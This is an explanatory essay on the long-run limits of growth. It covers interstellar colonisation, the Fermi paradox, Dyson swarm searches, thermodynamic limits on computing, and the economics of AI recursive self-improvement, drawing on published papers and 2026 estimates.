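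By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light, though the figure printed in the paper is a tenth of that. Only groups that kept launching extra probes in the hope of a lucky arrival would use much more mass.

Hanson and Sandberg differ partly over how far a probe can travel without stopping. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, which gives the fastest lineages time to take over. If probes can fly straight to other galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, there are only two or three generations and little time for selection. Dust limits the length of a trip, so it would determine how wasteful the frontier became.

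Colonists with other aims can also race without giving up those aims. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that all the data a replicator needs would weigh no more than a few grams, so instructions to use resources carefully later would add almost nothing to its mass. But later generations would have to follow those instructions. Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants race at all will depend on how well they coordinate during a crucial period.

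### Would civilisations choose to stop?

If expansion through space is easy, it is puzzling that we see no sign of other civilizations doing it. This is the Fermi paradox. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-copying probes could explore the whole Milky Way in under 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. Since no such probes are here, he concluded that no other intelligent life exists in the galaxy.

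In a 1983 passage that Hanson quotes, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argue that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so the ones that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to build empires. In earlier work they had assumed that populations would stop growing, and so concluded that expansion would be very slow.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth is unsustainable for any intelligent species. They note that some human societies have grown slowly and that humanity as a whole may be moving toward slower growth. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) cites their proposal as a good example of an explanation that questions common assumptions about alien economies and cultures.

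Their argument is good evidence against endless exponential growth, which the cubic limit rules out anyway, but it is a much weaker explanation for why we see no other civilisations. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that slow growth could still lead to space colonisation, and that a fast-growing civilisation could settle the galaxy before it collapsed. Even at 0.01% a year, a population could grow from one star to all 250 billion in the Milky Way in about 260,000 years, if travel didn't hold it back. McInnes suggests that a civilisation could also keep expanding by growing exponentially only at its frontier and living within its limits everywhere else.

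Others argue that advanced civilisations keep growing, but inward. In 2012, John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, that they move into ever smaller, denser and faster forms and eventually leave the visible universe. A more economic version of the argument is that a replicator should invest in whatever multiplies it fastest. Making itself smaller and more efficient might double its numbers in a few years, while a voyage to another star takes decades and brings back nothing for decades more. A colony ten light-years away would also be nearly useless to minds that think quickly, since they would wait 20 years for an answer.

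Inward growth probably comes first for this reason, but it isn't a permanent substitute for expansion. At the recent pace of improvement, conventional chips will reach their efficiency limit in the early 2040s, about when a probe launched today at a quarter of the speed of light would reach the nearest star. Reversible computers could go much further, but they need matter for hardware and a supply of blank bits. Only unknown physics could let inward growth continue forever.

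Even then, a civilisation wouldn't have to choose between getting more from each star and acquiring more stars. Total output is the output per star multiplied by the number of stars, so a civilisation that had made each star a trillion times as productive would gain even more from acquiring another one. Launching one fusion probe takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years. A complete Dyson swarm would produce that much in 14 millionths of a second, so a small minority of the civilisation could easily supply the energy for a launch.

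Armstrong and Sandberg object that arguments for staying at home require every group in every civilisation to want to stay, for as long as it could launch a probe. A single expanding lineage is enough to fill the available space. Some groups might want to spread their values, others to escape a government or survive a disaster. A government might even send probes everywhere just to stop its dissidents from getting there first. Hanson made a similar point in a 2003 debate with Robert Bradbury, who thought that advanced life would come to prefer staying hidden. Hanson argued that evolution will favour those who leave the most descendants unless someone controls the whole universe.

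This reply is convincing against the idea that most civilisations prefer to stay at home, but less convincing against the idea that someone prevents them from expanding. If one early civilisation had placed probes throughout the region and used them to stop anyone else from expanding, the sky could stay quiet without any agreement among later species. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that their result does little to weaken this explanation. Their result also does not show that anyone else exists. If intelligent life is rare enough, its rarity explains the absence of visitors, which is then no evidence about the limits on those who try to expand.

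### What searches for Dyson swarms have found

Astronomers have searched for Dyson swarms by looking for their heat. A swarm that absorbs starlight has to radiate the same amount of energy in the infrared, however efficiently it computes. A star with a swarm would therefore look unusually bright in the infrared compared with its visible light.

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive recent search of this kind. It combined visible and infrared measurements of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and picked out seven candidates, all small red stars called M dwarfs. Their infrared light matched what a swarm would emit if it captured 7 to 17% of the star's output and had a temperature between about 100 and 275 K.

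Dust around a young star can produce the same signal. In a later paper from the project, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones, and found that they looked like ordinary mature M dwarfs. The stars studied in more detail showed no signs of youth, so dust is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers did not find the real one.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) have since explained two of the seven using the James Webb Space Telescope. WISE, the infrared satellite that made the original measurements, can't separate objects a few arcseconds apart at the relevant wavelengths. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In Webb's much sharper images, the team found a distant dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, and these galaxies accounted for the extra infrared light.

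The other five candidates probably have the same explanation, though Webb has not yet confirmed it for them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven. Zackrisson and colleagues also cite new measurements showing that the infrared source is slightly off-centre from the star in most of the candidates, and radio signals, probably from galaxies, near several of them.

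The search is good evidence that swarms capturing most of a star's light are rare near the Sun. It covered five million stars, more than enough to show whether replicators had enclosed nearly every star in our neighbourhood. But that is only 0.002% of the Milky Way's stars, and the limits are weak for swarms that capture a small share of a star's light. Very cold swarms would also be hard to find, because a swarm at 30 K would emit mostly at wavelengths of about 100 micrometres, far beyond the 12 and 22 micrometres at which the candidates stood out. However, such a swarm would need 10,000 times the radiating area of one at 300 K to give off the same heat.

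Finding no swarms would not show that expansion is difficult, either. Hanson's racing colonists would leave much of the starlight unused because collecting it takes too long. Armstrong and Sandberg's civilisation could launch its probes from a single swarm in each galaxy, and a search of five million nearby stars would almost certainly miss that swarm.

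## How much can be computed once no new resources can be reached?

If the universe keeps expanding at an accelerating rate, any civilisation can do only a finite amount of computing. In that case, efficiency largely determines how much a civilisation computes in total, though it has little effect on how fast the civilisation spreads through space.

### A region that stops growing

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Since the late 1990s, astronomers have had evidence that the expansion is speeding up, apparently because empty space contains a small, constant density of energy. If that is right, distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually grow exponentially. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) calculates that anything more than about 18 billion light-years away then recedes faster than light, so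 no signal sent from here today could ever reach it.

Gravity holds our cluster of galaxies together, but everything else will drift out of reach in roughly 110 billion years. Krauss and Starkman give 150 billion because an error in converting our supercluster's size into metres makes it ten times too small. After that point, a civilisation has only the matter it has already collected, so it has a fixed stock of energy to use.

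*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) estimates the most energy a civilisation could collect. In its scenario, a shell of self-copying machines spreads out at almost the speed of light, turns the matter it meets into radiation and beams the energy home. Beams sent from beyond half the horizon distance never arrive, which leaves an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, so only an eighth of the energy from that volume arrives. The civilisation would collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, the mass-energy of some 2 × 10^20 Suns.

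Bringing the matter home instead of beaming its energy gives a result of similar size. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates that a civilisation could gather about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster this way, using more than 90% of the reachable mass as fuel. The yield would be about a hundred times smaller if dark matter and thin gas could not be used as fuel.

### What one Sun would pay for

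At the Landauer limit, a stock of energy pays for a fixed number of bit erasures at any given temperature:

bit erasures = energy ÷ (kT ln 2)

The Sun's mass, 2 × 10^30 kg, is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 joules. Erasing a bit at 3 K takes at least 2.9 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy is enough for at most about 6 × 10^69 erasures. Halving the temperature would double that number. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which sets the temperature of empty space, will halve in temperature about every 14 billion years.

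The example assumes that the civilisation can turn all of the Sun's mass into energy, but a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light through fusion during its life.

### Endless thought from a finite supply

Freeman Dyson argued, two decades before the discovery that expansion is accelerating, that a finite supply of energy could support thought forever. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, assumes that a mind depends on its structure, so that its owner could rebuild it from whatever works best in the cold. He also assumes that if an exact copy has all its internal energies reduced by some factor, in surroundings colder by the same factor, it will have the same thoughts more slowly by that factor. On these assumptions,

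thoughts per second ∝ T

power used ∝ T²

The energy needed for each thought falls in proportion to the temperature, so a mind that keeps cooling gets more and more thoughts from each joule.

Besides slowing down, the mind has to get rid of its heat. Dyson shows that the maximum power a very cold radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit is proportional to the cube of its temperature. As the mind cools, this maximum falls faster than its heat production, so at some temperature the mind can cool no further. From then on it would use power at a constant rate until its energy ran out.

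Dyson's solution is hibernation. The mind is awake for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator works all the time. If g falls in proportion to T, average heat production also falls as T³, and the radiator can keep up. Suppose the temperature falls as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe. Then

total thought ∝ ∫ gT dt ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2

total energy ∝ ∫ gT² dt ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3

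Any value of p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 gives endless thought from finite energy. Dyson chooses 3/8. To see the result as a series, divide the future into periods in which the age of the universe doubles, and count the first period as 1:

thought = 1 + 1.19 + 1.41 + 1.68 + 2 + … = infinity

energy = 1 + 0.917 + 0.841 + 0.771 + … = about 12

A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules for all of this, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. Its thinking would become extremely slow, since its total thought would double only each time the universe became 16 times older.

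A fixed amount of matter can also store only a fixed number of digital bits, so an immortal mind would eventually have to forget its past. Dyson suggests storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, which could hold more digits as the universe expanded. Such a memory's capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time.

### The step that fails

In an accelerating universe, the temperature cannot keep falling. The horizon, the distance beyond which nothing can reach us, fills space with faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. Krauss and Starkman point out that a mind could stay colder than this only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Once there is a minimum temperature,

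total energy ≥ constant × minimum temperature × total thought

so infinite thought would take infinite energy.

This rules out eternal thought, but the limit is very distant. If Dyson's society started at 300 K and followed his schedule, it would not reach the minimum temperature for about 10^95 years. By then, its total thought would have grown by a factor of about 10^21. Other problems, such as the decay of matter, could well end the society sooner.

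Krauss and Starkman also argue that the hibernation plan fails in a universe whose expansion doesn't accelerate. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. The mind will also lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because it receives only a finite number of background photons over all future time. When its thermal energy falls below the gaps between its energy levels, it will almost stop radiating.

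*The Beginning and the End* (2013), a study of the long-term future of life in the universe, reports that Dyson answered these objections by replacing digital computers with analog ones. It also cites Dyson as saying that his plan does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The arguments about clocks and energy levels therefore remain open to dispute, but the argument from a minimum temperature is much harder to rebut.

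### A limit of 10^120 bits

Dividing the 3.5 × 10^67 joules that a civilisation could collect by the energy needed to process one bit at the minimum temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Krauss and Starkman take this as the most information any civilisation could process from now on. A civilisation could avoid the losses from beaming energy home by computing where the matter is and sending back only the results. But each site would lose contact after a limited time, and the total would be only about a sixth as large.

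This happens to be close to an estimate for the past in Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, which calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. *A holographic bound on the total number of computations* (2013) also concludes that the visible universe can perform only a finite number of computations in the future, based on the information that leaves it as galaxies cross the horizon.

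A system growing exponentially would use up even 10^120 quickly, because that is only about 400 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, Krauss and Starkman calculate that growth in computing power would have to stop within 600 years. Their count starts from a single bit, so growth from today's level would have to stop sooner. The speed of light would prevent a civilisation from collecting energy that fast long before then.

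### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Saving energy until the universe is colder is a simpler plan than Dyson's. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest that we see no aliens because most of them are dormant. The background radiation will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could be used to erase 10^30 times as many bits as now. The mass-energy of the Earth would then be enough for more computing than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would be today.

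Fusion uses up so little of a star's mass that Sandberg and colleagues see no need for a sleeping civilisation to put out the stars or capture their light. It might want to prevent other losses, however, such as gas escaping when galaxies collide. The hypothesis therefore predicts that astronomers should find some natural processes suppressed for no apparent reason.

A civilisation can get the full factor of 10^30 only by computing almost infinitely slowly, because its own waste heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings. If it radiates a power P from a sphere of radius r, its temperature is

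T = (P ÷ 4πσr² + minimum temperature⁴)^(1/4)

When a system's own heat dominates, total erasures are proportional to P^(−1/4), so using the energy stock 10,000 times more slowly allows only ten times as much computing. The table shows this for a supercluster-sized civilisation, 326 million light-years across, that converts all the mass of its stars into energy.

| Time available | Working temperature | Total bit erasures | Gain over computing at 3 K |
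|---|---|---|---|
| Used now | 3 K | 6 × 10^84 | 1 |
| 10^33 years, in case protons decay | 8 × 10^-6 K | 3 × 10^90 | 400,000 |
| About 6 × 10^44 years | 10^-8 K | 2 × 10^93 | 300 million |
| No limit | About 10^-30 K | 2 × 10^115 | 3 × 10^30 |

(*That is not dead which can eternal lie* prints 10^80 for the second row, but its own inputs give about 10^90.)

In the last row, a pause of 100 quadrillion years would follow each erasure. The third row is more realistic, according to the paper. If matter lasts only about 10^33 years, waiting yields a gain of a factor of less than a million, still far more than conventional chips could achieve.

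Distance would slow such a civilisation too. A message would take 326 million years to cross it, so a computation in which every step depended on the whole system could complete only about 10^25 steps in 10^34 years. Work that could be divided into local tasks would not have this problem.

### Why there may be no need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation could start computing now without losing anything. Erasing a random bit moves its entropy (disorder) somewhere else, so the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any temperature.

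The price of kT ln 2 applies when the disorder goes into something that is already at a uniform temperature T. According to Bennett and colleagues, the aestivation argument assumes that the only place to put it is the background radiation. (Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised the argument fairly.) At present there are many other places, because the universe is full of objects at different temperatures. A heat engine running between a hot object and a cold one can supply the work to erase bits and put their disorder into the cold one. It can continue until the two temperatures are equal, by which time

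bits erased = (maximum entropy − starting entropy) ÷ (k ln 2)

The temperature of space doesn't appear in this formula, so waiting would not increase the number. No energy has escaped into space, so all of it will still be available when space is colder.

Waiting pays only when everything the civilisation owns is at the same temperature. It must then run its engines between its own matter and the background radiation. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the background has temperature T, then

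bits erased = (C ÷ k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For matter at 300 K, the second bracket is about 94 when the background is at 3 K and about 100,000 when it is at 0.003 K. Waiting for the colder background would therefore multiply the number of erasures by about 1,000. A civilisation that instead exploited every small drop in temperature as it occurred would add almost nothing to the initial 94, because the work from each drop is proportional to the square of the drop's size.

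Even at this stage, a civilisation could put off waiting by building an insulated container around some of the background radiation. It could dump heat into the container and recover it later, which it could not do with heat lost to open space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. The cooling of space would give it an extra reason to expand.

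This is a strong objection to aestivation as an explanation for the quiet sky, since a civilisation waiting to compute would still be active in the meantime, but a weaker one to the idea that most computing will happen late. In Bennett and colleagues' own model, a civilisation with nothing else left to exploit gains as much from waiting as Sandberg's group claimed. Computing early without reducing later computation also requires almost perfect control of heat. A civilisation that let its waste heat escape into space, as any present computer does, would still be able to compute less later. Bennett and colleagues add that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might invalidate both arguments, for example because a finite region can exchange heat with only a finite number of photons.

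### Is a colder Dyson swarm worth the material?

Unlike a stock of mass, starlight is hard to save for later. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, notes that a swarm could not store a star's output for long, since the stored energy would soon be enough to tear it apart. The swarm has to radiate energy as fast as it receives it. Its builders can choose only how far from the star to put it, which determines its temperature:

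T = T* × √(R*/R)

bit erasures per second = (4/3) × L ÷ (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

Here L is the star's power output, T* and R* are its temperature and radius, and R is the swarm's radius. The last bracket is the maximum efficiency of a heat engine operating between the star's temperature and the swarm's. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiated heat carries away a third more entropy than the same heat transferred by direct contact.

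The table applies the formulas to the Sun and assumes that the amount of material is proportional to the swarm's area.

| Temperature | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Bit erasures per second | Material needed, compared with 300 K | Computing per kilogram, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 K | 0.008 | 3 × 10^45 | 0.00002 | 790 |
| 1,000 K | 0.16 | 4 × 10^46 | 0.008 | 32 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 1 | 1 |
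| 30 K | 170 | 1.8 × 10^48 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

A colder swarm does more total computing but needs vastly more material. Wright concludes that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot swarm. The formula gives the most computing per kilogram at 4,300 K, which would melt almost any known material, so in practice the best temperature would be the highest at which computers could work.

Cooling the swarm from 300 K to 30 K would increase its computing output about tenfold but require 10,000 times as much material. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about as much as the Earth. A shell of the same thickness, but large enough to run at 30 K, would weigh as much as 30,000 Earths, more than 60 times all the planets combined. The material for one 30 K swarm could instead make 10,000 swarms at 300 K around other stars, which together would do nearly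 1,000 times as much computing. Running colder is worth the extra material only for a civilisation that has run out of new stars and still has unused material.

Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds little or no advantage in nesting the shells, because the total amount of computing depends on the temperature at which heat finally leaves the system, and a single shell with ideal engines could do as much at that temperature. Wright also considers a more practical kind of engine, which would achieve about 80% of the ideal output at 300 K.

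A swarm at 300 K would perform about 5 × 10^64 erasures in ten billion years, about a hundred-thousandth of the number that the Sun's entire mass-energy could power at 3 K. A civilisation that could convert mass into energy would therefore do most of its computing after the stars had gone out.

### What reversible computing would change

All these totals count bit erasures, but a reversible computer needs to erase very little. If only one operation in a trillion went wrong and had to be corrected, the Sun's mass-energy could power up to 6 × 10^81 operations at 3 K instead of 6 × 10^69. Computing in surroundings a trillion times colder would give the same gain, and a civilisation could combine the two.

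Bennett and colleagues point out that if errors occur at a steady rate, a reversible computer has an ideal speed, because slowing down reduces the friction of computing but allows more errors per operation. If each operation takes a time τ, then

entropy per operation = a/τ + bτ

where a measures friction and b the error rate. The total is smallest when τ = √(a/b), and its value is then 2√(ab). Slowing down any further would waste negentropy. A hundredfold saving from better error rates alone would require errors to become 10,000 times rarer.

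With a fixed error rate, the number of operations is finite, but it could be far larger than Krauss and Starkman's limit of about 10^120. Sandberg and colleagues expect errors to be very rare in the cold, because a civilisation with plenty of matter could make each bit large and heavy.

Krauss and Starkman reply that a mind with finite memory must eventually erase information to make room if it keeps observing the world. Running a reversible computer backwards does not clear observations that came from outside. A supercluster's matter could store about 10^69 bits, and once that memory was full, each new bit would require erasing an old one. The energy needed for each erasure would then limit how much more the civilisation could learn, though it could keep working with what it already knew using much less energy.

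## Can self-improvement keep growth going without more energy?

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips and electricity, so AI can keep improving for some time without more energy. Whether this improvement can keep accelerating by itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. On the evidence available in 2026, AI probably does not yet speed up its own research enough to sustain that acceleration, and even if it did, exponential growth could not last forever.

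Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. For a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. On unchanged chips, the energy needed for training would have fallen by the same factor. Graphics chips improving at their usual rate would have cut that energy by only a factor of six over the same period.

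People often call this process recursive self-improvement once AI contributes to it, but they use the phrase differently. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some writers mean any feedback from AI to its own development, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and Whitfill ask the narrower question of whether AI could keep progress accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same.

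### When progress speeds itself up

Suppose a data centre with a fixed set of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers, who work only on better algorithms. Once they have doubled algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can run 2,000 researchers. The next doubling will take less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much work. If it requires more than twice as much, progress will slow even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

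Economists summarise this with the return to research, r, which is the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of research effort yields. In the simplest model,

work for the next doubling = work for the last doubling × 2^(1/r)

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only if r is more than 1. The table supposes that the first doubling takes six months.

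| Return to research (r) | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6 weeks | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1 year | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 years | 256 years | 512 years |

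In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 20.5 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then. But progress can still be fast when the return is slightly below 1. At 0.8, the researchers would make their algorithms a thousand times as efficient in 12 years, without any more energy.

The model assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and that these researchers need only chips to run on. Each assumption is open to dispute.

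### How fast algorithms are improving

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how much less computing AI training takes each year to reach the same result. Several of the estimates cover pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time to double | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
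| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 21 months | 8 times |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 98 times |
| Pretraining in general | 3 times | 8 months | 243 times |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 7 months | 525 times |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 4 months | 100,000 times |

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends. At that rate, in under five years algorithms would improve by as much as conventional chips can still improve on the H100. But the estimates vary widely, and even the two that cover the whole of training imply five-year gains that differ by a factor of nearly 200.

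The difference between small and large models matters for anyone hoping to manage without more energy. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who made those two estimates, found that many improvements help most when a developer trains on a very large scale. An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme example:

capability = (algorithmic efficiency or training computing, whichever is smaller) × training computing

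If training compute stays at 100 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to a million, adds nothing more because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

Real progress is unlikely to be that rigid. But developers have increased the computing used for training four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so most of the evidence about algorithms comes from a period of rapidly growing energy use. Nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve if that growth stopped. Some of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Filtering the data more carefully probably gives a one-time boost, although AI could help produce some kinds of new data indefinitely.

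### Does AI speed up its own research enough?

AI can't yet do all the research, so the strength of the feedback also depends on how much a better model helps. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as

return to research × gain in research effort from more capability × gain in capability from more efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They take the return to research as 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both people and chips, have each grown about threefold a year. Raising the index by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%.

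Anthropic, for example, would have met this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its researchers 15% more productive. Experience over a longer period suggests a smaller gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude, or about 9% for each of the 16 points. Meeting the condition over the whole period would have required a nearly twelvefold increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

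The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% observed. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, the threshold would be about 42%. The evidence suggests the loop is still too weak, but another of the published estimates would reverse that conclusion.

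A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. As long as people and chips keep adding to research effort at a steady rate,

rate of progress with the loop = rate without it ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

At 9% per point, the strength is about 0.56, so AI would more than double the rate of progress. But if the supply of people and chips stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

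The loop also seems to be getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of its human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own programming had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that AI has become useful to researchers, but it also means that part of the extra effort comes from using more chips and electricity. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

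Forecasts of what happens after full automation are more favourable to the loop. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for one in which AI expands chip production. The loops that need more hardware are therefore more likely to last. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that a burst of software progress would fit more than three years of AI progress into one. In their model, the size of the burst depends partly on how far algorithms are from their ultimate limits.

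### Do more researchers need more experiments?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and if the hardware is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers must share the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training runs of released models and the rest for experiments and other training.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. The table shows how much research effort would rise if the number of AI researchers grew while computing for experiments stayed the same. It assumes that researchers and computing are equally important at the start.

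| Growth in number of AI researchers | Elasticity of 2 (easy to replace experiments) | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 (hard to replace experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | 2 times |

Experiments would barely slow the software loop in the first column, but in the last column it would stop almost at once, because even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort.

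Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, each gain in efficiency lets them run more tests on the same chips, which eases the shortage. But some ideas may work only on a large scale. If testing such an idea took a tenth of a company's chips for a month, the company could test at most 120 a year, however many researchers it had and however good its algorithms were. An experiment that gave a few teams extra researchers and others extra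 chips would help settle the question, though Cunningham and colleagues note that it would be expensive.

Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can find improvements for only one of them. Even if that stage then needed no computing, the total would fall by only half. Some parts of the work have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

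AI progress might also accelerate only on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and algorithm design. Algorithmic efficiency could then rise very quickly while the rest of the economy changed much less.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

A software feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can become self-sustaining when combined with others. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in the same field by 0.6% and research in the other by 0.5%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough to keep both accelerating. For more than two fields, the test is again whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1, much as the largest eigenvalue determines the Von Neumann growth rate.

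*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second connection, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation of an economy where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, but the result means that the feedback would keep growth accelerating until something outside the model limited it.

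Much of the strength of these wider loops comes from building more machines, which takes more energy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a simple model that shows how much difference this makes:

output = level of technology × (quantity of machines)^β

Growth accelerates if the return to research plus β, which measures how much output rises with the number of machines, is more than 1. One estimate puts the return to research at 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. If the number of machines is fixed, only the 0.32 counts and growth slows down. If machines can copy themselves and doubling their number doubles output, β is 1, the total is 1.32 and growth accelerates. Software has a much higher return to research than the economy as a whole, but for most products better ideas alone would not be enough to accelerate growth.

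Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of the economics of advanced AI. They find that machines that could do all production, including making more of themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it on its own.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect a much slower acceleration. In their model, output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit the total. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an unlimited supply of something that makes up 2% of the economy would raise total output by only 2%. An unlimited supply of 95% of the economy would raise it twentyfold, so most of the benefit comes late.

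In the January 2026 version of the paper, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. The paper compares a scenario in which AI eventually does every task and income becomes infinite with one in which people always do a few tasks and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The two scenarios are remarkably similar for the next 75 years, so these output figures hardly depend on which one occurs.

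Both figures are provisional. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did at different dates, and they warn that better data could change their results. In January, they estimated that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers, but they reduced this to 3 in the March 2026 version.

The two groups disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on American data since the 1950s, while Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already taken over software research. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority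 of weak links.

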